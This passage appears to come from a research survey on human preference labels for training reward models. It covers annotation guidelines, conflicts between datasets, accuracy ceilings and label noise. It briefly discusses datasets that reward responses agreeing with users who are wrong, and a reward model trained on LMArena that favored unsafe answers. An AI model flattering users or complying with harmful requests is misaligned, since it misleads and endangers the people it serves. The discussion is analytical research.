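An Anthropic red-teamer and an annotator following the InstructGPT training guideline would both click on the full answer, but the red-teamer would be picking it as the worst response. For Community Alignment, a tenant who has been through a similar dispute might favor the full answer and a landlord might favor the refusal, without either making a mistake.

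A reward model that had learned the first ranking perfectly would match the labels from the final-evaluation guideline on one pair out of three, and the labels from red-teaming on none.

The second ranking also depends on several judgment calls. An annotator who sees a dispute with a landlord as a legal matter can't use the exception, so the refusal probably ranks above the partial answer, and the ranking matches the one under red-teaming. Another annotator might think that a tenant who cuts a cheap padlock does very little harm. The exception then also covers the full answer, so the full answer ranks first, as in the training data. Three careful annotators could therefore follow the same instructions and produce all three rankings in the table.

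### Rules and opinions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines give annotators a rule to apply, whether or not they agree with it, and the resulting labels are useful for training a model to apply one standard consistently. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own views, so the labels are useful for learning how people's views differ. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose one approach, because a dataset that mixes them works poorly for both purposes.

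Röttger and colleagues had separate groups label the same Twitter posts for hate speech. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, while another applied detailed criteria. The second group agreed with each other far more than the first. A third group, given only a short definition of hate speech, agreed about as little as the first. To get people to agree, the developer apparently has to spell out the standard rather than just tell them that one exists.

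Labelling instructions can ask annotators which response they prefer themselves, as in Community Alignment, or which response best fits a given description, as in CommunityBench. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response offers support through faith, and another gives secular reassurance that healing takes time. A religious annotator for Community Alignment might choose the first and a secular annotator the second, and both labels would be correct. CommunityBench annotators instead read a profile of a community's identity, values and style, then judge which response matches it in stance, tone and relevance. If the profile described a forum for atheists, it would be an error for the religious annotator to choose the faith-based response.

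Whether a guideline is descriptive or prescriptive affects what counts as label noise. Under a descriptive guideline, a label is wrong only if it misreports the annotator's own view, whereas under a prescriptive one, a sincere label can also be wrong if it breaks the rules. Anthropic's helpfulness data mix the two. A worker who prefers a response with a made-up air fare has broken a rule, while one who prefers a warmer tone has given an opinion, but both labels look the same in the dataset.

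When two principles conflict and the guideline doesn't say which takes priority, annotators have to use their own discretion, so a prescriptive guideline becomes descriptive in the hardest cases. In its final-evaluation guideline, OpenAI explicitly told annotators to use their best judgment in borderline cases and to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Words such as "much" and "slightly" also leave room for discretion.

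OpenAI's separate guideline for judging toxicity is narrower. Annotators compared continuations of sentences, some of which were already offensive. If all the continuations were plausible, annotators had to rank a slightly less toxic one above a slightly more plausible one. They still had to decide what was toxic, but they had less freedom to decide how much weight to give toxicity.

### What happens when researchers change the instructions

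A change in how often annotators agree is weak evidence of whether the majority now prefers a different response. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B. Two annotators picked at random agree about 58% of the time. If a clearer guideline raises the number who prefer A to 90, agreement rises to about 82%, but A still wins. If a different guideline lowers the number from 70 to 30, B wins instead, even though agreement is still 58%.

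Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) measured annotator agreement before and after rewriting the instructions for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark that tests reward models on prompts combining text and images. For the general prompts, three annotators judged whether each of two responses was correct and which was better. In pilot rounds, some annotators had marked responses wrong over points that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The new instructions told annotators to count only major errors and major omissions, such as a long caption that says little more than "this is a photo of a person".

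After these changes, all three annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a response was correct, up from 61%. When three annotators split two to one on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so this is equivalent to a rise from 74% to 83% in agreement between pairs. When annotators compared responses, what the paper calls "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%.

The new instructions probably changed some verdicts too, since a vague caption with no false statements could pass under the old instructions but not the new ones. That could change which response counts as better, because this benchmark ranks a correct response above an incorrect one. But the figures measure only agreement, which rose. Part of the rise may also come from practice, as the researchers refined the instructions over several pilots.

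The answer format can change labels even when the criteria stay the same. When HelpSteer2's annotators chose between responses directly instead of rating them, many ties became preferences, which changed those labels without reversing them.

Ratings also leave some of the decision to the developer. HelpSteer2's annotators rated several qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity, so a developer who wants a single winner may have to combine the ratings. Suppose both responses about boiling eggs get 4 for helpfulness, but the short one gets 1 for verbosity and the long one gets 4. The short response wins 3.8 to 3.2 if the developer subtracts 0.2 points for each point of verbosity, but the long one wins 4.8 to 4.2 if the developer adds 0.2 points instead. The annotators may never know which formula the developer used.

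*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) used two kinds of label to measure how well a response about vaccines suited a particular concern and opinion. Annotators either scored a single response from 1 to 5 or compared two, with "equal" as a third option. Unlike a choice between two responses, a score can be reused to compare a response with any number of others that the annotator did not see alongside it.

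Choosing a favorite records less than ranking does. A Community Alignment annotator who picks one response out of four produces three labelled pairs but doesn't order the other three responses. Ranking all four would produce six pairs. In the padlock example, picking the full answer doesn't show whether the annotator prefers the partial answer to the refusal. Anthropic's workers could press one of the two middle buttons on their scale to show that they barely had a preference. The company left those comparisons out of its data, which removed many of the close calls.

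*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much guidance to give a language model annotator. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9 under six prompts and turned the scores into preference pairs. They then trained the same smaller language model on each set of pairs using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, and averaged its results on five benchmarks.

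| Prompt for the model annotator | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| Score one response at a time, no guideline | 43.45 |
| Score two responses together, no guideline | 41.47 |
| Two together, with an explanation first | 41.75 |
| Two together, with a general guideline | 41.30 |
| Two together, with a general guideline and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two together, with detailed questions about the task and an explanation | 40.33 |

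He et al. conclude that simple prompts work best and that detailed guidelines do harm. The evidence for scoring one response at a time is reasonably good, as this method beat every alternative by at least 1.7 points. The evidence against guidelines is weaker. The general guideline only described score bands, such as 8–9 for an "exceptional response", without saying what makes a response exceptional. The detailed questions came from a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the annotator had to base its score on how many it answered "yes". A guideline carefully written by a person might have done better.

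In three of the five benchmarks (MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard), another language model grades the answers, so a high average may partly mean that the annotator and the grader favour similar answers. The averages also don't show how many labels changed, because switching prompts could reverse a fifth of the labels and still lead to similar averages.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to showing that a change of guideline can reverse which response counts as better, because it applied two guidelines to the same pairs. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once, independently, for harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers also collected labels for a single overall preference.

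Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on overall preference. When the researchers checked a sample of the labels, they approved at least 90% of those from separate questions about helpfulness and safety, but fewer than 80% of those from a single question about overall preference.

A likely reason is that the overall question leaves each annotator to decide how to weigh harm against help. Suppose two annotators agree 68% of the time when both criteria favor the same response, but only 50% of the time when the criteria conflict, because each then picks a response at random. Overall agreement would be 61.7% if the criteria conflicted on about 35% of pairs. The true share could be quite different, but the example shows that a moderate amount of conflict would be enough to explain the drop.

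Early discussions suggested that workers would find it hard to judge helpfulness separately from harm, so Dai and colleagues wrote two guides to explain the distinctions. From about 200 candidates, they kept only 70, all of whom had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. Developers who add a second question to an existing task without similar guides and screening may see a smaller gain.

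Each pair in the dataset has both a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label, so comparing them can reveal reversals, which the agreement rates don't show. Dai and colleagues illustrate a reversal with the request "How to become a serial killer". A response that refuses and warns of the legal risks is better on harmlessness, while one that follows the request more fully is better on helpfulness. This single example doesn't show how common reversals are.

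Anyone counting the pairs where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels differ would first need to check what each label means. In the harmlessness data, as in Anthropic's red-teaming, the "winning" response is the more harmful one, so a comparison that overlooked this would get every pair backwards. The count would also include some noise, because two people answering the same question about helpfulness disagree 31% of the time. A helpfulness label and a harmlessness label can therefore differ even when the change of question isn't the cause.

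## Which preferences do existing datasets reward, and where do they conflict?

Most preference datasets reward direct answers and clear formatting, but they conflict over whether a response should, for example, refuse a risky request, make a joke or use informal language. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) measured the preferences in seven datasets and found that some features raise a response's chance of winning in one dataset and lower it in another. Labelling guidelines may explain part of these conflicts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators.

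### Turning labels into named preferences

Four of the seven datasets appeared in earlier sections: Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, PRISM, Community Alignment and Reddit votes from SHP. The others are LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people send a request to two models and vote for the better answer; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; and the mixture of preference data used to train the Tulu 3 language models. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math questions.

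An OpenAI model then turned each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. In the egg example, both responses give the same boiling times, so much of that content cancels out and the difference mostly reflects the five extra paragraphs.

A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder compresses this difference into 32 numbers, called features, and reconstructs the difference from them as closely as it can. Training pushes most of the features to zero, so a typical pair has only about four nonzero ones. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it. Each dataset has its own autoencoder and therefore its own features.

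To describe a feature, Movva and colleagues showed GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strongly active and asked what distinguished the responses. GPT-5-mini then marked which response in each of 300 other pairs better fit the description. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. The researchers kept the 160 of 224 features for which this correlation was statistically significant. This test is fairly lenient because, with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features at once, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. A description can therefore pass and still miss most of what activates its feature.

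The last step is a regression that predicts the label from one feature at a time:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and the regression estimates α, β and γ from the data. The length term matters because annotators often favor longer responses and many features correlate with length (refusals, for example, tend to be short).

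The paper reports each effect as a change in win rate. This is the predicted chance that response A wins when it has more of the feature, minus its chance of winning when response B has more, with the difference in length held constant. The researchers shuffled the order of the responses, so the two chances should be about equally far from 50%. A change of −31 points therefore means the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response wins about 65.5%.

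### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues also predicted labels from all of a dataset's features together and compared the results with a reward model's, trained on the same dataset. They used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives response A a higher chance of winning in a random pair where annotators preferred A than in a random pair where they preferred B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

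The features had an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for the reward models, so they captured about two-thirds of the reward models' improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for LMArena and 77% for PRISM, but only 30% for Anthropic's data. A list of named preferences therefore describes LMArena's labels well but misses most of what a reward model can learn from Anthropic's.

There may simply be fewer differences to name between the paired responses in Anthropic's data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that the two responses in a pair were much more alike there than in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

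Many Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response, which allowed another check. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with about a third for randomly chosen inactive features. This is encouraging, although the choice-blindness experiment showed that people's written reasons can be unreliable.

### What a dataset can measure

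Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the responses in a pair differ on the relevant feature, whichever one wins, and expressed if the feature also predicts the label. *Value Imprint* (Obi, 2024), an earlier audit, classified the values in three datasets and found that knowledge and information seeking dominated, while justice and well-being were rare. But a value that appears equally in both responses can't explain why one won.

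A preference for bold text is much easier to measure in some datasets than in others. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare responses on 40 traits in LMArena, PRISM and MultiPref. The two responses differed in their use of bold and italics in about 60% of LMArena pairs but only 2% of PRISM pairs. One likely reason is that PRISM's developers told the models to write no more than 50 words (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The models averaged 89 words, which still leaves little room for formatting. We can therefore learn almost nothing from PRISM's labels about whether its annotators like bold text.

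Zhang and colleagues directly tested how the responses in a preference dataset affect what models learn from it. They kept PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose whichever response better expressed a given value, such as respect for tradition. They then trained language models on these choices and compared how strongly the trained and original models expressed that value. When the responses were sampled independently, whether from one model or 21, the trained models won only slightly more than half of the comparisons. When one model wrote a set of responses with instructions to make their values diverse, the trained models won about 70% to 90%.

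The labelling rule was the same each time, but GPT-4o rarely had a real choice between independent samples. On a separate set of everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four independent responses included one that expressed traditional values. Asking for responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

### Where the labels conflict

The table shows some of the main conflicts that Movva and colleagues found. The numbers show how many points the win rate changed. Entries without a number come from a further test, in which GPT-5-mini looked for the same feature in 10,000 pairs from each dataset.

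| Feature of the response | Raises win rate | Lowers win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfills a request instead of refusing | LMArena (31), Tulu 3 (10) | Anthropic (14), PKU-SafeRLHF (34) |
| Makes a joke | Reddit (3), LMArena | Anthropic |
| Uses informal language | Reddit (7), LMArena | PRISM |
| Is critical and stresses bad consequences | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Gives a definite answer or opinion | Reddit (8) | PRISM (8) |

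The signs of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. For Reddit, the researchers kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. For PRISM, they compared only the best and worst responses to each prompt. Both choices remove close calls, which probably makes the effects look larger, while label noise makes them look smaller. If random mistakes reverse 20 of every 100 labels, a true effect of 30 points shrinks to 18. Random mistakes can't change an effect's sign unless they reverse more than half the labels, so noise alone is a poor explanation for why a feature clearly helps in one dataset and hurts in another.

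The datasets conflict most over refusals. In LMArena, a refusal counts 31 points against a response, while in Anthropic's data, engaging with a violent or illegal request counts 14 points against it. Findeis and colleagues also found that LMArena users dislike refusals. Based on their figures, the response that refuses more wins roughly 15% of the time in LMArena, 35% in PRISM and 60% in MultiPref. These estimates come from rounded numbers and don't control for length.

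However, the requests in the two datasets may be quite different. All four examples of LMArena refusals that Movva and colleagues print involve fiction, some of it sexual, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers tried to provoke bad behavior. The same person could want a chatbot to write an explicit story and to refuse to help with a burglary. The 14 points are also an average over Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so the effect might be larger on the red-teaming data alone.

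The conflict still matters for training. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. Its accuracy was 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had apparently learned to give higher scores to the answers that the benchmark counts as wrong. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest raised accuracy to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the benchmark's other questions.

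The disagreement over jokes is much weaker. A three-point change on Reddit means the more humorous comment wins about 51.5% of the time. The conflict over informality partly depends on what a language model counts as informal. When Findeis and colleagues compared GPT-5.1-Chat with GPT-4o, Gemini rated them about equally casual (0.03 on the same −1 to 1 scale), while Claude rated GPT-5.1-Chat far more casual (0.63). The gap between these two ratings is much larger than the 0.07 difference between LMArena and PRISM in how strongly they reward casual language.

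An average can also hide disagreement within one dataset. Community Alignment's annotators strongly prefer lists on average, and prose lowers the win rate by 48 points. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of these annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model that learns the average will mispredict this group's preferences fairly consistently.

### Agreeing with the user

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examines whether preference datasets favor responses that agree with the user. A language model graded how strongly each response supported or challenged the user's claims, and whether those claims were valid. The preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of Anthropic's pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for LMArena and 1.5 for Community Alignment.

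However, the grader rated many pairs as equally agreeable, especially in Community Alignment (70%). When the two responses differed, annotators preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and LMArena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The difference between Anthropic's data and LMArena therefore comes from how often the responses in a pair differ in agreeableness, whereas Community Alignment's annotators seem to care less about it.

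The datasets differ more when the user is wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of agreement is 23.4 points in LMArena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Community Alignment gap is so close to zero that it may not reflect a real preference. The grading is also imprecise, because three language models often disagreed about which response was more agreeable (kappas of 0.29 to 0.41).

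*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice, two-thirds of them from PRISM and the rest from UltraFeedback and LMSYS. Preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Preference data can therefore reward warmth without rewarding agreement in general.

### Are the instructions responsible?

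Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that annotation procedures help explain their results, because LMArena users may choose a personal favorite while Community Alignment annotators may think more about values. This is possible, but Community Alignment also asked people which response they personally preferred. Its prompts and responses also differed from LMArena's, and either difference could have produced the gap.

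PRISM and Community Alignment measure different preferences. They share an instruction, but it covered what to talk about, not how to choose a response, so we can learn little about labelling guidelines by comparing the two datasets.

Prompts can change preferences even within one dataset. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for 18,319 LMArena votes. Humor was among the most distinctive reasons in conversations about the arts and humanities, and almost absent in those about computer science. GPT-4o was guessing at people's motives, but the pattern is plausible. Some of the conflict between datasets over jokes could come from Reddit users asking different kinds of questions. PRISM participants' dislike of definite opinions may reflect their many conversations about abortion and religion.

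The responses being compared can also create a misleading preference. In Community Alignment, responses that mention sustainability do 34 points worse, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left. In one example, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or buying secondhand to help the environment. The annotators probably disliked the change of subject. The model had been told to express diverse values, so it added environmental advice that users hadn't asked for. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

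The type of annotator seems to matter less, at least in MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all labeled the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues found that all three favored similar traits, but to different degrees. Non-experts rewarded long responses more than experts did, and GPT-4-Turbo rewarded them slightly more than non-experts did. Groups that differ more, such as Reddit voters and Anthropic's red-teamers, could still have opposite preferences on some traits.

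The evidence that differences in instructions explain why the datasets conflict is strongest for refusals. Anthropic's red-teaming task was designed to count the less harmful reply as the preferred one, while LMArena users could vote for whichever model did what they asked. The evidence is much weaker for jokes, because Reddit voters not only had no labelling instructions but were also judging comments that people had written for a forum, where a joke may be more welcome than it is from a chatbot.

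## How accurate can a reward model be on labels that people dispute?

When two annotators pick different responses, a reward model can match only one of them, so any dataset with disputed pairs has an accuracy ceiling below 100%. The ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which annotators agree. If two annotators agree 63% of the time, the best possible model could score from 63%, if the disagreement is concentrated in some pairs, to 75.5%, if it is spread evenly over all of them. Mistakes in training labels usually do less damage than mistakes in test labels, at least when they are random.

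### Where the 60–70% figure comes from

In the RewardBench paper, Lambert and colleagues write that older test sets, such as Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and OpenAI's summary comparisons, have accuracy ceilings between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree. Their source, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), gives that range for how often annotators agree, based on rates of 63% for Anthropic's data and 72.6% for InstructGPT. These agreement rates are not limits on a model's accuracy, and the InstructGPT data isn't one of the two test sets they name.

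The RewardBench paper's results also exceed the supposed ceiling. The best model on Anthropic's helpfulness test set scored 75.7%, and the best on OpenAI's summaries scored 76.7%. These test sets contain 6,192 and 9,000 pairs, so sampling error is only about one point either way, which is too small to explain why the scores are above the ceiling.

### From agreement to a ceiling

In the egg example, 73 of 100 annotators prefer the short response, A. A model that always ranks A first matches a randomly chosen annotator 73% of the time, and no other strategy does better. Two randomly chosen annotators agree only if both pick A or both pick B, which happens 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. The model's rate is higher because it always ranks the majority's choice first, while a second annotator is sometimes in the minority.

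If a share p of annotators prefers A, then for that pair

best accuracy = max(p, 1 − p)

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Let d be the majority's lead, which is 0.46 for a 73–27 split. The best accuracy on a pair is (1 + d)/2, and agreement is (1 + d²)/2. Since d is between 0 and 1, d² is at most d, so the best accuracy is never lower than agreement.

For a whole dataset with average agreement a, the average of d² is 2a − 1. The average of d must be at least that large. It also can't exceed √(2a − 1), because the average of a set of numbers is never more than the square root of the average of their squares. Therefore

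a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 63% gives a ceiling between 63% and 75.5%, and agreement of 72.6% gives one between 72.6% and 83.6%. Here are three patterns of disagreement that all produce 63% agreement:

| How annotators split | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|
| Unanimous on 26% of pairs, 50–50 on the other 74% | 63% |
| 90–10 on 37% of pairs, 60–40 on the other 63% | 71% |
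| 75.5–24.5 on every pair | 75.5% |

The ceiling equals the agreement rate only in the first pattern, where annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair. Real datasets probably contain many pairs in between, such as the egg example, and each of these raises the ceiling above the agreement rate.

The derivation assumes that the labels are independent draws from one pool of annotators working under one guideline, and that the model's input doesn't identify who supplied each label. Anthropic's 63% measures agreement between two pools, researchers and crowdworkers, while the test labels come from crowdworkers alone. Suppose 90% of crowdworkers but only 65% of researchers prefer A. A researcher and a crowdworker then agree 62% of the time, yet a model that always ranks A first matches 90% of the crowdworkers' labels.

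This may be how a model could reach 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. If the 63% figure described a single pool of annotators, a score that high would require a perfect model and annotators who split in nearly the same proportion on every pair. Crowdworkers probably agree with each other more often than with researchers. They also judged replies in conversations they had written themselves, so the wording of a prompt may give the model clues about that worker's taste. For OpenAI's summaries, the annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which allows a ceiling of up to 83%, so the model's score of 76.7% is unsurprising.

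*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels rather than preferences, has a sensible rule for scores that exceed a ceiling by more than the margin of error. The researchers take such a score as a warning that they set the ceiling too low, that test labels leaked to the model, or that they calculated the ceiling and the score under different conditions. They rule out the conclusion that the model is superhuman.

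### What majority votes change

If several people label each test pair and the developers keep the majority choice, the label is more likely to match what most of the pool prefers. When a share m of the pool prefers the more popular response, a majority of three annotators picks it with probability m³ + 3m²(1 − m). The ceiling for predicting the vote therefore rises on every pair where the pool leans one way:

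| Split in the pool | Ceiling, one label | Ceiling, majority of three | Ceiling, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 75.5–24.5 | 75.5% | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Taking a majority vote doesn't help with an evenly split pair, so a dataset of only unanimous and 50–50 pairs would keep its ceiling of 63%. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that taking the majority choice of three annotators can raise agreement on OpenAI's summaries from 72% to 77%. This suggests that most annotators would prefer the same summary in some of the disputed pairs.

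A higher accuracy ceiling doesn't mean that more people will be happy with the model's choices. If annotators split 60–40 on a pair, 40% of them still prefer the other response, however many people vote.

A ceiling is also hard to estimate from a handful of votes. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, proposes two ceilings, one of which is the average share of the five votes that went to the winner, 74.1%. The paper describes this as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four, but the formula includes the rater's own vote. If all five designers chose at random, the average would still be about 69%, because the winner always gets at least three of the five votes. The 74.1% is therefore weaker evidence of shared taste than it looks.

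The other ceiling assumes that a perfect model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 vote right and guesses on 3–2 votes. This ceiling can be too low, because a 3–2 vote doesn't mean that designers in general are evenly divided. If 70% of them prefer one design, that design wins 70% of the 3–2 votes, and a good model could learn to predict this. The ceiling can also be too high, because even when designers are evenly divided, 37.5% of votes come out 4–1 or 5–0 by chance. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% on its data as suspect, but a score slightly above that could be genuine.

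The emotion study avoids part of this problem by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one group's labels and scoring the model on the other's. If the labels were coin tosses, the first group's majority would predict the second group's labels only 50% of the time, which is the correct ceiling. But splitting the annotators means each estimate uses labels from half as many people.

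### Wrong labels in training

Random mistakes in test labels directly lower a model's score, as in the earlier example where the score fell from 75% to 62%. Similar mistakes in the training labels might barely change the model's accuracy.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, and mistakes then reverse 30% of all labels. A now wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the labels, so a model with enough training data will still rank it first. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores that best fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.49. With enough data, random mistakes that reverse fewer than half the labels shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order.

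Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment described earlier, found roughly this pattern in Anthropic's data. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0% to 50% of about 160,000 training pairs, then tested the resulting reward models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The smaller of two models, DeBERTa-v3-base, lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of the labels swapped. Its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%.

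The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved for DeBERTa when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for Gemma-2-2B, which has 23 times as many parameters, when about 33% were wrong. Wu concludes that accuracy can hide serious damage to the training data. Smaller gaps alone are weak evidence of damage, though, because a model should be less confident when its labels are less reliable.

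Changes in the ranking matter more than the drop in accuracy. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped it ranked 20% differently. Accuracy fell much less because some of these changes turned wrong rankings into right ones. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

Wu also used the models for best-of-N sampling. Another language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, a reward model trained on swapped labels picked the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels graded that pick. The benefit of picking from more responses shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% it disappeared. The models trained on swapped labels still gave their own picks higher scores as the number of responses grew. A developer can't use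 those scores to check for a problem, because the highest of 64 scores can never be lower than the highest of the first 32. The grader was also trained on disputed labels, so its scores are a useful reference point but not a measure of true quality.

Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed both models' ability to separate good responses from bad ones, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. I would have expected the reverse. If annotators split 50–50 on a pair, swapping its labels leaves the split unchanged, whereas reversing a clear preference teaches the model something false. Wu suggests that reward models learn most from pairs with small gaps, but under the Bradley–Terry loss a reversed clear preference produces an even larger gradient on the scores. The finding needs replication before anyone relies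 on it.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared two kinds of error. Their reward model learns from labels that run from −3 (much worse) through 0 (equal) to 3 (much better), and it learns cut-off points that translate score gaps into these levels. They trained it on HelpSteer2 after either moving some labels one level up or down or replacing them with a random level. These are the average RewardBench scores:

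| Share of training labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level changes "systematic", but each label was equally likely to move in either direction. A one-level change can at most turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. It can't reverse a preference, so it is unsurprising that the model still performed well. Replacing a label at random reverses a preference three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of preferences.

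Small differences in the table mean little, because results seem to vary a lot between training runs. The score on reasoning questions went up from 61.9% to 72.4% when the share of random labels rose from 50% to 75%. The noise tests also didn't include a standard Bradley–Terry model, so they can't show that graded labels make a reward model more robust.

Real errors can be far from random. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

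### Should developers train on disputed pairs?

Swapping labels simulates mistakes, but people also disagree for good reasons. Gooding and Mansoor studied real disagreement by training four reward models, each on 2,000 pairs from OpenAI's summary comparisons. The four training sets were the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a set spanning different agreement levels, and a random sample. In one low-agreement pair, 22 annotators split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip.

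The model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate on 1,267 random test pairs, and the one trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate. Its advantage over the model trained on a random sample is less convincing, because a difference of a couple of points could be chance with a test set of this size. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and that a model learns only superficial lessons from such pairs.

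The choice of training pairs also affected which qualities the models rewarded. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The high-agreement model's scores correlated more strongly with the ratings for factual consistency (0.75, against 0.35 for the model trained on a spread of agreement levels), while the other model's scores correlated more strongly with the ratings for relevance (0.74 against 0.51). Filtering out disputed pairs can change which qualities a reward model favors, even if it improves the labels.

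*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that reward models trained on noisier comparisons made worse choices, and it suggests that developers may need to remove ambiguous pairs. But in a simulation the researchers know the true reward and add the noise themselves. With real annotators, a disputed pair may contain useful information about a difference in taste.

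### Confident scores on disputed pairs

A reward model could in principle show that people disagree by giving two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues, who compiled the ten causes of disagreement, found that standard reward models mostly don't. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested each on 500 new pairs. One model, which learned to predict HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5, produced these average score gaps:

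| Type of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 1.57 |
| Disputed | 1.22 |
| Disputed, with a significant preference on each side | 1.34 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.86 |

The gaps on disputed pairs were somewhat smaller than on agreed ones, but even the gaps on the most strongly disputed pairs were much closer to those on agreed pairs than to those on ties. The size of the gap was no better than guessing at identifying these disputes, with an AUC of 0.488 (guessing gives 0.5). Much larger models did no better on MultiPref, with AUCs of 0.494 for a 27-billion-parameter model and 0.400 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

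This is partly because developers often train on the majority label, which treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous vote. But on MultiPref, training on every annotator's label made the Bradley–Terry model less confident in general without making it better at identifying disputed pairs. Its average confidence fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties, while its AUC for finding disputes fell slightly, from 0.458 to 0.438.

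Pairwise accuracy doesn't reflect this overconfidence, because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Afsharrad and colleagues measured the gap on pairs that a model got wrong. On RewardBench, it averaged 3.83 for a standard Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 for their model with graded labels. This is encouraging, but a model that shrank all its gaps, including those on pairs it got right, would show the same improvement.

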